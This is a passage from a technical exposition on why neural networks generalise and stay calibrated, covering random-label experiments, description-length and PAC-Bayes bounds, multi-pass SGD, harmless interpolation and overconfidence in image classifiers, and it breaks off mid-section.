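The comparison model has to be fixed before sampling, but a bound can still cover changes that depend on the data. The model with the lowest population risk in the class, within a given size limit, doesn't depend on the data. No changed model that stays within the class and the size limit can have lower population risk, so a bound against the best model covers every such change.

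### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested whether standard image classifiers belong to classes simple enough for such bounds. They replaced the labels of the training images with random ones and trained the same networks with the same settings. The table shows their results on CIFAR10, which has 50,000 training images in ten categories, for networks trained without weight decay or altered copies of the images. With the true labels, all four networks reached 100% training accuracy.

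| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Random labels took only slightly longer to fit than the true labels. On ImageNet, with about a million images and 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels without retuning.

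The small Inception network has a generalisation gap of 0.14 with true labels and 0.90 with random ones. Any bound on this gap that depends only on the architecture, the training method and the number of examples must be at least 0.90 in both cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Rademacher complexity of such networks is close to 1, and that similar reasoning applies to the VC dimension.

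A uniform bound over the whole class is still too loose to be useful, even if it only has to hold for the true distribution. Golikov points out that large networks can fit the correctly labelled training data and additional, randomly labelled data at the same time. The class therefore contains networks that classify the training set perfectly but do very poorly on new images, and a uniform bound has to cover them even if training never returns them.

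*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this undermines the classical explanation. If training effectively searched a simple class, random labels would produce a high training error, because no simple model could fit them. But training fits them almost perfectly, so the effective class is not simple, even though the networks do well with true labels.

Random labels also show how badly local optimality in training risk can fail to imply local optimality in population risk. Suppose a network trained on random labels from ten categories gives its chosen category a probability of 0.99 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine. It is right on about 10% of new images. Forecasting 0.1 for every category would lower its population log loss by 3.8 but raise its training log loss by 2.3.

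### Charging for complexity one model at a time

The union bound gives every candidate the same allowance for error. Instead, we can choose a weight P(h) for each model before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and let the bound for h fail with probability δP(h). The total chance of failure is still at most δ. For a loss with range Δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

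A natural weight is P(h) = 2^(−L(h)), where L(h) is the length in bits of a description of h, in a code where no description is the beginning of another. Then ln(1/P(h)) is L(h) ln 2, so models with short descriptions get tight bounds. With 50,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, a one-kilobyte model has a penalty of about 0.24. A 100-kilobyte model has a penalty of about 2.4, which makes the bound useless because it exceeds the largest possible loss. The bound can be informative only if the description takes less than about 2.9 bits per training example.

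This fits the experiment with random labels. Fifty thousand random labels from ten categories contain about 166,000 bits, or 3.3 bits per example, and a network that reproduces all of them must have a description about that long. The bound is then above 1, as it should be. A network that fits the true labels might have a much shorter description, and the bound could then be useful.

PAC-Bayes bounds (from "probably approximately correct") extend this to a distribution Q over models. In Golikov's form, the penalty is of order √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/n), where the relative entropy KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from the distribution P of initial weights. If many nearby networks perform equally well, Q can spread over all of them, which gives a smaller penalty than concentrating Q on one. But the bound applies to the average risk of networks drawn from Q, and the risk of the network that people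 actually use may differ from that average.

Describing the pair (f, g) takes a description of f plus about seven bits to say which of 100 corrections produced g, so almost all of the length again comes from f. Litman and Guo add that the PAC-Bayes penalty becomes useful at practical scale only when someone has optimised P along the training path, so the explanation still depends on that path.

### Stability of the procedure

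Another approach is to bound how much one training example can influence the result, instead of counting models. A procedure is uniformly stable with constant β if replacing one training example never changes the returned model's loss on any case by more than β. The expected generalisation gap is then at most β. This is because a training example and a new example come from the same distribution, so swapping them turns a training loss into a loss on new data, and by assumption the swap changes the loss by at most β.

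If a forecaster uses the observed frequency of heads in n coin tosses, replacing one toss changes the forecast by at most 1/n. Under squared loss, β is therefore at most 2/n, or 0.002 for 1,000 tosses. The exact expected gap for 1,000 tosses of a fair coin is 0.0005. The same argument applies to the loss difference between f and g. If replacing one example can change that difference only slightly, the expected difference between the gaps is also small.

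Zhang and colleagues object that uniform stability depends only on the algorithm, not on the labels. A procedure with an expected generalisation gap of 0.9 on random labels must have a β of at least 0.9, and the same β applies when it trains on true labels. Weaker definitions of stability do depend on the data, but the weakest is equivalent to bounding that gap directly, and Zhang and colleagues say it has been hard to use.

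### Nagarajan and Kolter's construction

One response to the random-label experiments was to apply uniform convergence only to the networks that training returns on realistic data. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, construct cases where even this restricted version fails.

In their simplest case, each input has two parts. The first is a reliable signal of the class y, which is +1 or −1, and the second is pure noise in D dimensions, where D is much larger than the number of training examples, m. A linear classifier starts from zero and takes one gradient step for each example. Its output is the sum of a signal term and a noise term:

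- On a new case, the signal term is 4y. If D is 1,000 times m, the noise term has a standard deviation of about 1, so the classifier is almost always right.
- On a training case, the noise term is about 32y, because the weights contain a copy of that example's noise. The output is about 36y, and the classifier is right.
- If we reverse the sign of a training case's noise and leave everything else alone, the noise term becomes −32y. The output is about −28y, and the classifier is wrong.

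Reversing the noise in every training case therefore gives a "bad" dataset on which the classifier is always wrong. Because the noise is symmetric around zero, this dataset is as typical as the original. A uniform bound may exclude a small fraction of unusual datasets, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. If the excluded datasets have a total probability of at most a quarter, the bound must still cover some datasets together with their bad versions. The classifier trained on the original has an error rate of 1 on the bad version but a population error close to 0, so the bound has to be close to 1. The theorem states that the actual generalisation gap is at most ε, while the tightest uniform bound over the classifiers that the procedure returns is at least 1 − ε.

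They found the same pattern in a network trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.1. The test error fell as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label accordingly, the network misclassified all the moved points. In a separate experiment with m training images of handwritten digits, the test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), while several published bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68.

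The classifiers generalise well, so the failure lies in the method of proof. Deleting the noise weights from the linear classifier leaves its training error at zero and changes its population error rate by about 0.00004, so γ is tiny for this change. No uniform bound over the returned classifiers can show this. Nagarajan and Kolter limit their result to two-sided bounds, which cover both R − R̂ and R̂ − R, and leave open whether uniform convergence works for training with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay.

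Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that one can apply uniform convergence to a surrogate instead of the returned model. They split the returned model's expected gap into the surrogate's gap plus the differences between the two models in population risk and in training risk. They are using the same identity for f and g in the other direction.

The main example is linear regression with more features than examples, where the returned model fits every noisy outcome exactly. The surrogate is the model that the same procedure would return if the outcomes had no noise. If the noise has variance σ², the returned model has a training risk of 0 and, under suitable conditions on the inputs, a population risk close to σ², so its gap is about σ². The surrogate's training risk and population risk are both close to σ², so its gap is close to zero, and uniform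 convergence can be used to prove this.

This is a good answer to the claim that uniform convergence is useless here, but it explains only part of the result. Showing that the returned model predicts about as well as the surrogate requires a separate argument about how the fitted noise affects new predictions. Negrea and colleagues acknowledge this by describing their method as a way to separate what uniform convergence explains from what it doesn't. The surrogate is also only a proof device, because nobody can remove the noise from real outcomes.

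Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks resemble their linear example in combining a simple overall pattern with small fluctuations specific to the training set. They suggest that some bounds for modified networks may succeed because the modification suppresses these fluctuations.

### What the bounds for language models cover

Researchers call a bound non-vacuous if it guarantees better performance than random guessing. Several such bounds now exist for language models, and most apply to a modified version of the model.

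*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* treats whole documents as the independent examples. For a model with 124 million parameters, it bounds the population log loss at 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. To make the description short enough, the researchers trained a heavily restricted version of the model. Its measured loss on new documents was 10.53 bits per token, while the ordinary version reached 4.35. The bound for the ordinary version was 70.76, which is vacuous. The restricted version often produced ungrammatical text.

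Bounds that count tokens instead of documents can stay non-vacuous with much milder compression. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* obtains such bounds for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which people use in practice.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* tightens the token-level bound. Let C be the length of the model's description, in natural-log units, per training token. The margin above the training loss is approximately

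C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + the loss from compression,

where V is the vocabulary size and Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. With 20 training tokens per parameter and three bits per parameter, the paper estimates the margin at about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). The training loss is about 2 nats and random guessing gives about 11. The guarantee covers a version of the model with rounded parameters and smoothed predictions. Like the earlier token-level bounds, it covers only next-token prediction in the training contexts, and the researchers acknowledge that the link to complete new sequences needs further work.

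A shorter description of the model would reduce C. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) obtains one by describing how to train the model instead of listing its parameters. A student model generates candidate training batches, and a teacher model trained on real text selects one. The description records only the selected batch's position among the candidates, and anyone with the same starting model can use these positions to repeat the training exactly. Each selection takes few bits when the student's and teacher's predictions are similar. The total is about one bit per parameter for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. With the other figures unchanged, the first three terms of the margin then fall from about 1.7 nats to 0.7.

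This bound also becomes tighter for larger models, which we would not expect from parameter counts alone. But it applies to the student, and the teacher has no guarantee of its own. When Qiu and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the bound was best after about one pass, although the training loss kept falling.

Zhu and colleagues bound the accuracy of models after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. They first train a teacher without restrictions, then transfer its abilities to a student whose changes from the base model have a very short description. Only the student's description counts towards the penalty in the bound. With their 456,285 mathematics questions and 64 sampled answers per question, the penalty for a 5,000-bit update would be about 7 percentage points. Across four domains, the guaranteed accuracy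 is 9–51% above that of the base model, Qwen3.5-4B, and 6–11% below the student's measured accuracy.

The penalty leaves out the base model because the base model was fixed before the fine-tuning. Leaving it out is valid only if the questions are independent of the base model's training data, which is hard to ensure when the questions are public. The guarantee also holds only for new questions from the same distribution.

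*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies a sharper PAC-Bayes inequality to language models that evaluate examples. The loss lies between 0 and 1, and the bound is on population risk averaged over a distribution of predictors, as in other PAC-Bayes results.

These results show that the certified models do not merely memorise, but they are much too loose for an argument about calibration. For yes-or-no predictions under log loss, guaranteeing a smooth calibration error of at most 0.01 requires that no permitted post-processing lower the population risk by more than 0.0002. With a description of one bit per parameter and 20 independent examples per parameter, the Hoeffding version of γ is about 0.26 for changes that alter the loss by at most 1 on any example. Even if the variance of the loss difference were negligible, Bernstein's inequality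 would give a γ of about 0.02, which is a hundred times too large. A holdout set of about 130,000 independent examples would be enough to test 1,000 candidate changes to an accuracy of 0.0002, provided that each loss difference has a variance of at most 0.0002.

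## What training follows when the risks do not settle the choice

Many models can have the same population risk, so even its exact value does not determine which model a learning procedure returns. The choice among them depends on details such as the initial parameters, the step size and how often the procedure reuses each example.

### Models that tie

Suppose, as before, that half of the restaurant's bookings come by phone and half online, with no-show rates of 10% and 30%. Suppose also that every online customer leaves an email address and no phone customer does. The manager fits a forecast of the form

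b + w₁ × online + w₂ × email,

where "online" and "email" are each 1 or 0. With b = 0.1, every pair of weights that adds up to 0.2 gives the true no-show rate for every booking the restaurant currently receives. All these models have the same training risk, whatever the ledger contains, and the same population risk. They differ only for a phone customer who leaves an email address. If all the weight is on "online" the forecast for that customer is 0.1, and if all of it is on "email" the forecast is 0.3.

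Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the training risk fastest. If both weights start at zero, every step changes them by the same amount, because the two features are always equal. If the rates in the ledger match the true ones, the weights end at 0.1 each, and the forecast for the unusual customer is 0.2. If the manager had recorded "email" as 2 or 0, each step would have changed w₂ twice as much as w₁, the weights would have ended at 0.04 and 0.08, and the forecast would have been 0.26. The forecast therefore depends on the units of one column in the ledger, although neither risk does.

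Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) call this problem underspecification in *You Are What You Eat*, borrowing the term from D'Amour and colleagues. Many parameter settings can achieve the same loss while solving the task in different ways, and those differences may appear only outside the training distribution.

Models that tie on population risk can also differ on ordinary cases. Under squared loss, a model that forecasts 0.2 for phone bookings and 0.3 for online bookings has a population risk of 0.155, and so does one that forecasts 0.1 and 0.2. The first is wrong about phone bookings and the second about online bookings. Models near the minimum risk can differ less. If two models are each within e of the lowest possible squared-loss risk, the average squared difference between their forecasts is at most 4e. But even with e = 0.0001, one model could forecast 0 and the other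 1 on one case in 2,500, if the outcomes of those cases are coin flips.

### One pass over fresh examples

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient of the risk from one example or a small batch at a time. A fresh example is independent of the current parameters w, so its expected gradient is the gradient of the population risk at w. A small enough step therefore lowers the population risk on average, and SGD never has to calculate that risk.

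A forecaster states a probability v of heads for a fair coin and is scored by squared loss. After a toss with outcome y (1 for heads, 0 for tails), SGD with step size η changes v to v − 2η(v − y). The average of 2(v − y) over fresh tosses is 2(v − 0.5), the slope of the population risk at v.

This doesn't protect the forecaster from an unlucky sample. If the step size at toss t is 1/(2t), the forecast after each toss equals the frequency of heads so far. After one pass over ten tosses with seven heads, the forecast is 0.7, which is also the empirical risk minimiser.

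With a fixed step size, the noise in the gradients also limits how far the risk can fall. If the forecast is off by a, the next step changes the expected excess risk from a² to (1 − 2η)²a² + η². The excess settles at about η/4, or 0.0025 for η = 0.01. To guarantee a smooth calibration error of 0.01, we needed a gap of at most 0.0001, which here requires a step size of about 0.0004. So one-pass training removes easy gains in population risk only down to a size that depends on the step size and the number of examples.

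A general guarantee holds for convex losses if no gradient is longer than 1 and training starts within distance 1 of the best parameters w*.

1. A step with gradient g changes the squared distance from w to w* by at most −2η g·(w − w*) + η².
2. For a fresh example, the expected value of g·(w − w*) is at least R(w) − R(w*), because the population risk is convex.
3. The squared distance starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 0. Adding up n steps therefore shows that the average excess risk along the way is at most 1/(2ηn) + η/2.

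With η = 1/√n the bound is 1/√n, or about 0.0045 for 50,000 examples. By convexity it also applies to the average of the parameters visited. Neither the number of parameters nor the training risk appears in the bound. This makes one-pass training the best case for the three-step argument, although neural networks are not convex and step 2 fails for them.

### What changes on the second pass

Step 2 also fails when SGD reuses an example. The parameters already depend on that example, so its gradient is no longer an unbiased estimate of the population gradient. *On-Average Stability of Multipass Preconditioned SGD and Effective Dimension* (2026) gives the same dependence as the reason a standard stability analysis fails after the first pass. In the coin example, the average gradient over the ten stored tosses is zero at v = 0.7, while the slope of the population risk there is 0.4, so the forecast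 will stay near 0.7 however many more passes SGD makes.

The damage can be much worse than this. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, study convex losses that may have sharp corners. They prove that from the second pass onwards the worst-case excess population risk is of order

1/(ηT) + η√T,

up to a fixed maximum, where T is the total number of steps. With 10,000 examples and the step size that suits one pass, 0.01, the second term is about 1.4 after two passes. Ignoring constant factors, the excess goes from about 0.02 to its maximum. The best step size for two passes is about 0.0006, which still gives about 0.17. Getting back to 0.02 would take around 10,000 passes with steps 10,000 times smaller than the original ones.

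Their construction relies on a model that has low training risk by coincidence. Suppose each example is a random subset of a long list of codes, with each code included with probability one half. A model that points at one code has a high loss on every example containing it. With 20 examples and ten million codes, about ten codes appear in none of the training examples. A model that points at one of these codes has a low training loss but a high loss on half of all new examples. During the first pass, SGD can't identify such a code because it hasn't processed the later examples. By the end of the pass, the parameters can encode the whole sample, and the loss function is designed so that the following steps lead to one of these codes.

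This is a worst case, with just over 512 parameters per training example and a loss function built to produce the result. Vansover-Hager and colleagues leave smooth losses as an open question. They also show that after a single pass, the training risk can be far above its minimum even though the population risk is close to its minimum. The returned model then does worse on its training examples than on new ones. So premise 2 of the three-step argument, that training makes every available improvement, can be false for training risk while being approximately true for population risk.

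Repeating data can also help. For linear regression, *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) compares one pass over the data with many. With d parameters, N examples and noise variance σ², many passes reduce the excess risk to about σ²d/(2N), which for σ² = 1 is the d/2n found earlier for regular models. After one pass, the excess risk is at least proportional to σ²dκ/N, where κ is the ratio between the steepest and the shallowest curvature of the risk. κ can be arbitrarily large, and when it is large, a single pass ends long before the parameters have moved far enough in the shallow directions. *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* (2026) considers outcomes that depend on the input only through a few hidden directions. For some of these problems, when the number of examples is proportional to the dimension, multi-pass SGD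 learns a hidden direction that one-pass SGD learns nothing about.

Whether another pass helps depends on whether unfinished optimisation or sampling error is the larger problem. The language-model experiments by Qiu and colleagues don't settle this. They show how many passes gave the best bound, but the population risk may have been lowest after a different number.

### The same network with fresh and reused images

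Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, measured how much reusing training images matters for image classifiers. They trained each network twice with the same settings and number of steps. The "real world" run made 100 passes over 50,000 images, and the "ideal world" run made a single pass over 5 million. The real-world network's test error equals the ideal-world network's test error plus the difference between the two, so the analysis never uses the training error.

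CIFAR-10 doesn't have 5 million images, so they generated 6 million similar ones with a diffusion model and labelled them with a classifier that is 98.5% accurate. They stopped both runs once the real-world network had a training error below 1%. They mainly measured soft-error, one minus the average probability the network gives to the correct label. For 500 randomly chosen architectures, the soft-errors of the two runs were often within 3 percentage points, even where the real-world network did much better on its training images than on new ones.

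In one comparison, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a fully connected network that can represent everything the convolutional one can. Both reached almost zero training error on 50,000 images, but the convolutional network did much better on new images. It also learned much faster in the ideal world, where there was no fixed training set to fit. The researchers suggest explaining the quality of the returned model by how quickly the procedure lowers the population risk, instead of by which of the many training minima it tends to reach. This question is more convenient to work with, but there is still no theory of why one network learns faster than another.

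The match did not extend to log loss. In a comparison of three measures for a ResNet-18, a standard image network, the test loss of the two runs diverged drastically while the soft-error stayed close. Training to convergence on reused images makes the weights grow and pushes the predicted probabilities towards 0 and 1, which training on fresh images generally doesn't do.

Soft-error can't detect this problem because it isn't a proper loss. For the classifier that is right on 90% of new cases and states confidence c, the soft-error is 0.9 − 0.8c, which is lowest when c is 1. Raising c from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the soft-error from 0.108 to 0.101 but raises the log loss from 0.470 to 0.692. The experiment is good evidence that reusing data often does little harm to the answers, but it isn't evidence that reuse leaves calibration intact, and the result for log loss suggests that reuse harms it.

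Nakkiran and colleagues also report that the gap between the two worlds is larger with few examples or without data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), and that it can be large even for linear regression.

### When fitting the noise does no harm

Suppose each case has a true label of +1 or −1, and someone has flipped 10% of the recorded labels at random. The best possible classifier disagrees with about 10% of the training labels and 10% of new ones. An interpolating model matches all of its training labels, and whether this harms its predictions depends on how it fits the flipped ones.

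Nakkiran and colleagues cite work by Nakkiran and Bansal suggesting that interpolating networks tend to behave like samplers, which give each answer as often as it occurs among similar cases. With 10% label noise, a sampler disagrees with a new label 18% of the time. Other models do almost as well as the best classifier. Litman and Guo credit Bartlett and colleagues (2020), among others, with showing that interpolation can be harmless, mainly for linear and kernel models and only if the variances of the input directions fall off suitably.

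For example, a linear model might be trained on 1,000 cases, each with one strong feature, equal to its true label, and 100,000 weak features, which are independent noise with variance 0.001. Gradient descent on squared loss, started from zero, returns the interpolating model with the smallest weights.

The weak features of a case work like a signature, since those of two different cases have almost nothing in common. The model can fit a flipped label by attaching a correction to that case's signature, which hardly affects any other case. Let S be the total variance of the weak features, here 100. The weight on the strong feature is then approximately

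0.8n/(n + S),

or 0.73. On a new case the model's output is therefore about 0.73 times the true label, plus an error from the 1,000 stored corrections with a standard deviation of about 0.06. It almost never gets the true label wrong, so it disagrees with about 10% of new recorded labels, like the best classifier, and with none of the training labels.

The example depends on three conditions:

- The number of strong features is small compared with n, so fitting their weights costs little.
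- The effective number of weak features, (Σv)²/Σv² for variances v, is large compared with n. Otherwise the corrections interfere with new cases.
- The total variance of the weak features is small compared with n. Otherwise the model fits even the correct labels through signatures and learns little from the strong feature.

If each weak feature had a variance of 1, S would be 100,000 and the weight on the strong feature would drop to 0.008. The model would still fit every training label, but it would get the true label of a new case wrong about 47% of the time.

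In the harmless version, removing all the weak features from the model would raise the squared-loss training risk from 0 to about 0.37 and lower the population risk by about 0.004. An argument that training leaves no change that would lower the population risk is therefore wrong here, though the missed reduction is tiny. The result also concerns squared loss and classification error, whereas under log loss a model that stores noisy outcomes with certainty can have infinite population risk, as the lookup table did.

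### Signal and noise during training

Litman and Guo try to explain harmless fitting in networks whose internal features change during training. They track the errors on all the training examples together. A direction is a pattern of errors across the examples, such as "too high on the first and too low on the second". The signal channel contains the directions in which training reduced the loss, and the reservoir contains those in which it did not.

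Suppose two bookings have identical records but one party came and the other didn't. Any change to the parameters moves both forecasts by the same amount. Training can correct the average of the two errors, which is in the signal channel, but it can't reduce the difference between them, which is in the reservoir. Litman and Guo prove that errors in the reservoir have no effect on any test prediction, because an error can affect test predictions only by moving the parameters, and these errors never move them.

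Their other results cover the signal channel and need stronger assumptions.

| Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|
| Errors in the reservoir affect no test prediction | Outputs vary smoothly with the parameters; training takes very small steps |
| Changes in training outputs determine changes in test outputs | The same, plus squared loss |
| Fitted noise builds up more slowly than signal | Replacing two training examples changes the relevant gradient by only about 1/n |
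| One batch gives an unbiased estimate of a step's effect on population risk | The batch is independent of all earlier training |

The theorem about the reservoir is not enough to show that interpolation is harmless. Under squared loss, an error in the reservoir stays there for the whole run, so a network that fits every noisy label has no errors in the reservoir. All the noise it fitted is in the signal channel, and a further argument is needed to show that fitting this noise changes test predictions very little. Litman and Guo give an exact formula for that change only when the network's features stay fixed.

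The second result doesn't guarantee good predictions either, because the relation between training and test outputs depends on the network and on the path training took. Litman and Guo note that two networks can follow identical paths on the training examples and still give different outputs on a new one.

The third result comes from separating the average gradient from its random fluctuation. Over a training time T, a real signal moves test predictions by an amount proportional to T. Noise contributes at most about T/√n + √(ηT/b), where n is the number of training examples, η is the learning rate and b is the batch size. Longer training makes the second term small relative to the signal, but the first term also grows in proportion to T. With 50,000 examples, the first term stays at about 0.0045 of the signal, apart from constant factors.

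### A rule for skipping updates

The last result in the table leads to a practical rule. For one parameter, let μ be the mean of the gradients from the b examples in a batch and σ² their variance. Leave out one example, take a small step using the others, and see how much the loss on the omitted example falls. Averaged over the choice of omitted example, the fall is the step size times the average product of two different examples' gradients, which equals

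μ² − σ²/(b − 1).

Litman and Guo's rule updates the parameter only if this quantity is positive. An ordinary update lowers the loss on the batch whenever μ isn't zero, partly because each example's gradient helps to reduce its own loss. The rule excludes that contribution.

For b = 64, the mean must be larger than σ/√63, or about 0.126 standard deviations. If σ is 1, a mean of 0.2 is large enough and a mean of 0.1 isn't, because the square of the mean must exceed 1/63, or about 0.0159, and the squares are 0.04 and 0.01. If every gradient is either +1 or −1, at least 37 of the 64 must have the same sign.

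The threshold is lenient, since about 32% of batches still pass when the true gradient is zero and the individual gradients follow a normal distribution. The rule is much more effective against memorising single examples. If only one example in the batch has a non-zero gradient for some parameter, the product of any two examples' gradients is zero, so μ² equals σ²/(b − 1) and the parameter doesn't change.

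A real but rare pattern looks the same as a memorised accident. Suppose one parameter affects only the forecast for 29 February. Fewer than one in 1,000 batches of 64 bookings would contain two or more for that date, and the rule leaves the parameter unchanged in all the others. The rule would therefore slow the correction of the leap-day defect.

The rule also depends on fresh batches. The earlier classifier is right on all its training cases and 90% of new ones, with a confidence c of 0.99. The gradient for the log-odds of its confidence is c − 1 on a right answer and c on a wrong one. On fresh cases the mean is 0.09 and the variance 0.09, so a typical batch of 64 passes and lowers the confidence, as it should. On a batch of old training cases, every gradient is −0.01 and the variance is zero. The batch passes and raises the confidence further, which makes predictions worse. Litman and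 Guo acknowledge that reuse breaks the guarantee, and bound the resulting error by how far the distribution of a reused batch is from that of a fresh one.

They tested the approach by adding it to Adam, a widely used optimiser, or its variant AdamW. Their algorithm estimates the mean and variance from running averages over batches and reduces updates gradually near the threshold.

- On division modulo 97, a small transformer trained on 25% of the problems reached 95% accuracy on the rest after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 for AdamW.
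- A network learning to solve a physical equation from noisy starting data reached the target error in 2.4 times fewer steps than AdamW with its best learning rate.
- They fine-tuned a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferred and rejected answers, after swapping the two answers in 30% of the pairs. Accuracy on clean preferences rose from 0.566 with AdamW to 0.641, and the model stayed about three times closer to its starting point.

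These large improvements support the idea that agreement between examples helps to separate signal from noise. But the models are small, and ordinary training is already known to fit noise on these tasks or to memorise before it generalises. The results measure accuracy and prediction error, so they don't show whether the rule would also keep a model calibrated.

### The Bayesian version

Bayesian inference has an explicit formula for breaking ties. It starts with a prior distribution over parameters and weights each setting w by exp(−nR̂(w)), where R̂ is the training log loss. The posterior probability of a region is proportional to the total weight in it, so one region can be more probable than another because its models fit better or because it contains a larger volume of models that fit almost as well.

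The statistician Sumio Watanabe worked out how this balance changes with the amount of data. As Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present the result, minus the log of a region's total weight, called its free energy, is approximately

nR̂(u) + λ ln n,

where u is the best setting in the region and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures the complexity of the model there. A lower λ means that the risk rises more slowly around u, so a larger volume of nearby settings does almost as well. For a regular model with d parameters λ is d/2, and for neural networks it can be much smaller. The posterior favours the region with the lowest free energy.

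Suppose that a complex solution has a training risk 0.01 lower than a simple one, but its λ is higher by 10. With 1,000 examples, the better fit lowers the complex solution's free energy by 10 and the higher λ raises it by 69, so the simple solution has a much higher posterior probability. With 100,000 examples, the better fit lowers it by 1,000 and the higher λ raises it by only 115, so the complex solution is more probable. The switch happens at about 9,100 examples. If the two solutions have the same training risk, only the λ term differs, and the simpler one is more probable at any sample size large enough for the approximation to hold. With 1,000 examples, a difference of 1 in λ makes it about 1,000 times more probable.

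Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues caution that SGD doesn't necessarily find the parameters that the posterior favours. They cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues in which transformers learned to solve regression problems from examples in their input. Training first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ, then moved to one with a higher λ that had memorised the training problems. This resembles how the posterior changes as n grows, with training steps in place of training examples. The formula's prediction for a particular network depends on this resemblance, which nobody has proved holds in general.

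## What calibration experiments show

Experiments can test this account's prediction that a network near an optimum of the training risk should be calibrated on new data if rescaling its confidence would move the training risk and the population risk in the same direction. If the network is much more accurate on the training data than on new data, the two risks are lowest at different levels of confidence, and the network should be overconfident on new data.

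Most of the experiments report the expected calibration error, or ECE. The researchers sort a classifier's predictions into bins by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, giving larger bins more weight. If half of the predictions have a confidence of 0.9 and are right 80% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.6 and are right 60% of the time, the ECE is 0.05. Like the measure based on unrestricted relabelling, ECE can jump when forecasts barely change, so differences of a percentage point mean little.

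### Overconfident image classifiers

In 2005, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks were typically well calibrated on yes-or-no questions. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues reported that this was no longer true of the much larger networks then in use. They also tested several corrections, each fitted on a separate validation set. Temperature scaling divides the scores from which a network computes its probabilities by a single constant, which changes the confidence of every answer but never the answer. Matrix scaling replaces each score with a linear function of all the scores, so it has many more parameters. The table gives the ECE on test images for some of their networks.

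| Images | Network | No repair | Temperature scaling | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.85% | 2.02% | 13.24% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53% | 1.26% | 25.49% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | ResNet, 110 layers | 4.60% | 0.83% | 1.00% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.48% | 1.86% | did not converge |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ResNet, 152 layers | 0.44% | 0.17% | 0.17% |

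The second row is a counterexample to the simple form of the three-step argument. Changing one number removed most of the ResNet's miscalibration, but training had not made that change. Guo and colleagues suggest that once a network classifies almost all of its training images correctly, it can still lower the training loss by becoming more confident. The earlier classifier that is right on all its training cases and 90% of new ones behaves the same way.

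The last column shows training risk and population risk diverging during recalibration itself. With 100 categories, matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters, and fitting them on 5,000 validation images made the ResNet's calibration worse. With 10 categories, it has only 110 parameters, and it worked almost as well as temperature scaling.

Guo and colleagues also tracked a 110-layer ResNet as it trained on CIFAR-100. After they reduced the learning rate at epoch 250, its test log loss began to rise while its test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%. Someone who chooses a network by its test error will therefore prefer the later, more overconfident version.

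"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" reports worse calibration in deeper and wider networks, in networks with batch normalisation (a way of stabilising the signals between layers) and in networks trained with less weight decay. The paper doesn't claim that any of these causes miscalibration, and each can also affect how closely a network fits its training images.

The low ECE for SVHN has at least two possible explanations. The network trained on about 600,000 images, compared with 45,000 for CIFAR-100, so its training risk and population risk may have been closer together. But its test error was also only 1.98%, and a classifier that is overconfident at every confidence level cannot have an ECE above its error rate. Guo and colleagues prefer the explanation based on low error. Results from a classifier of Reuters news articles support this explanation, because it had an ECE of 0.85%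 and an error rate of 2.97% after training on only 4,388 articles.

### Why newer classifiers did better

In 2021, Minderer and colleagues studied newer image classifiers, including vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. These newer families tended to be better calibrated than the earlier convolutional networks, according to the description of the results in *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues, 2022).

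Błasiok and colleagues attribute the difference to larger datasets, which would make a network that is locally optimal for the training loss close to locally optimal for the test loss too. This explanation is consistent with their theorems, but they did not test it, and the comparison between generations can't test it because architectures and datasets changed together. Minderer and colleagues emphasize architecture more.

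Carrell and colleagues designed an experiment that separates the two. They start from an inequality that always holds:

test ECE ≤ training ECE + |test ECE − training ECE|.

The first term on the right depends on optimisation. The second, the calibration generalisation gap, depends on how training data differ from new data.

One experiment used only the cars and trucks from the synthetic images that Nakkiran and colleagues had made to compare fresh and reused data. A small vision transformer made 100 passes over 10,000 images, and another with the same design made a single pass over a million, so both processed the same number of images in total.

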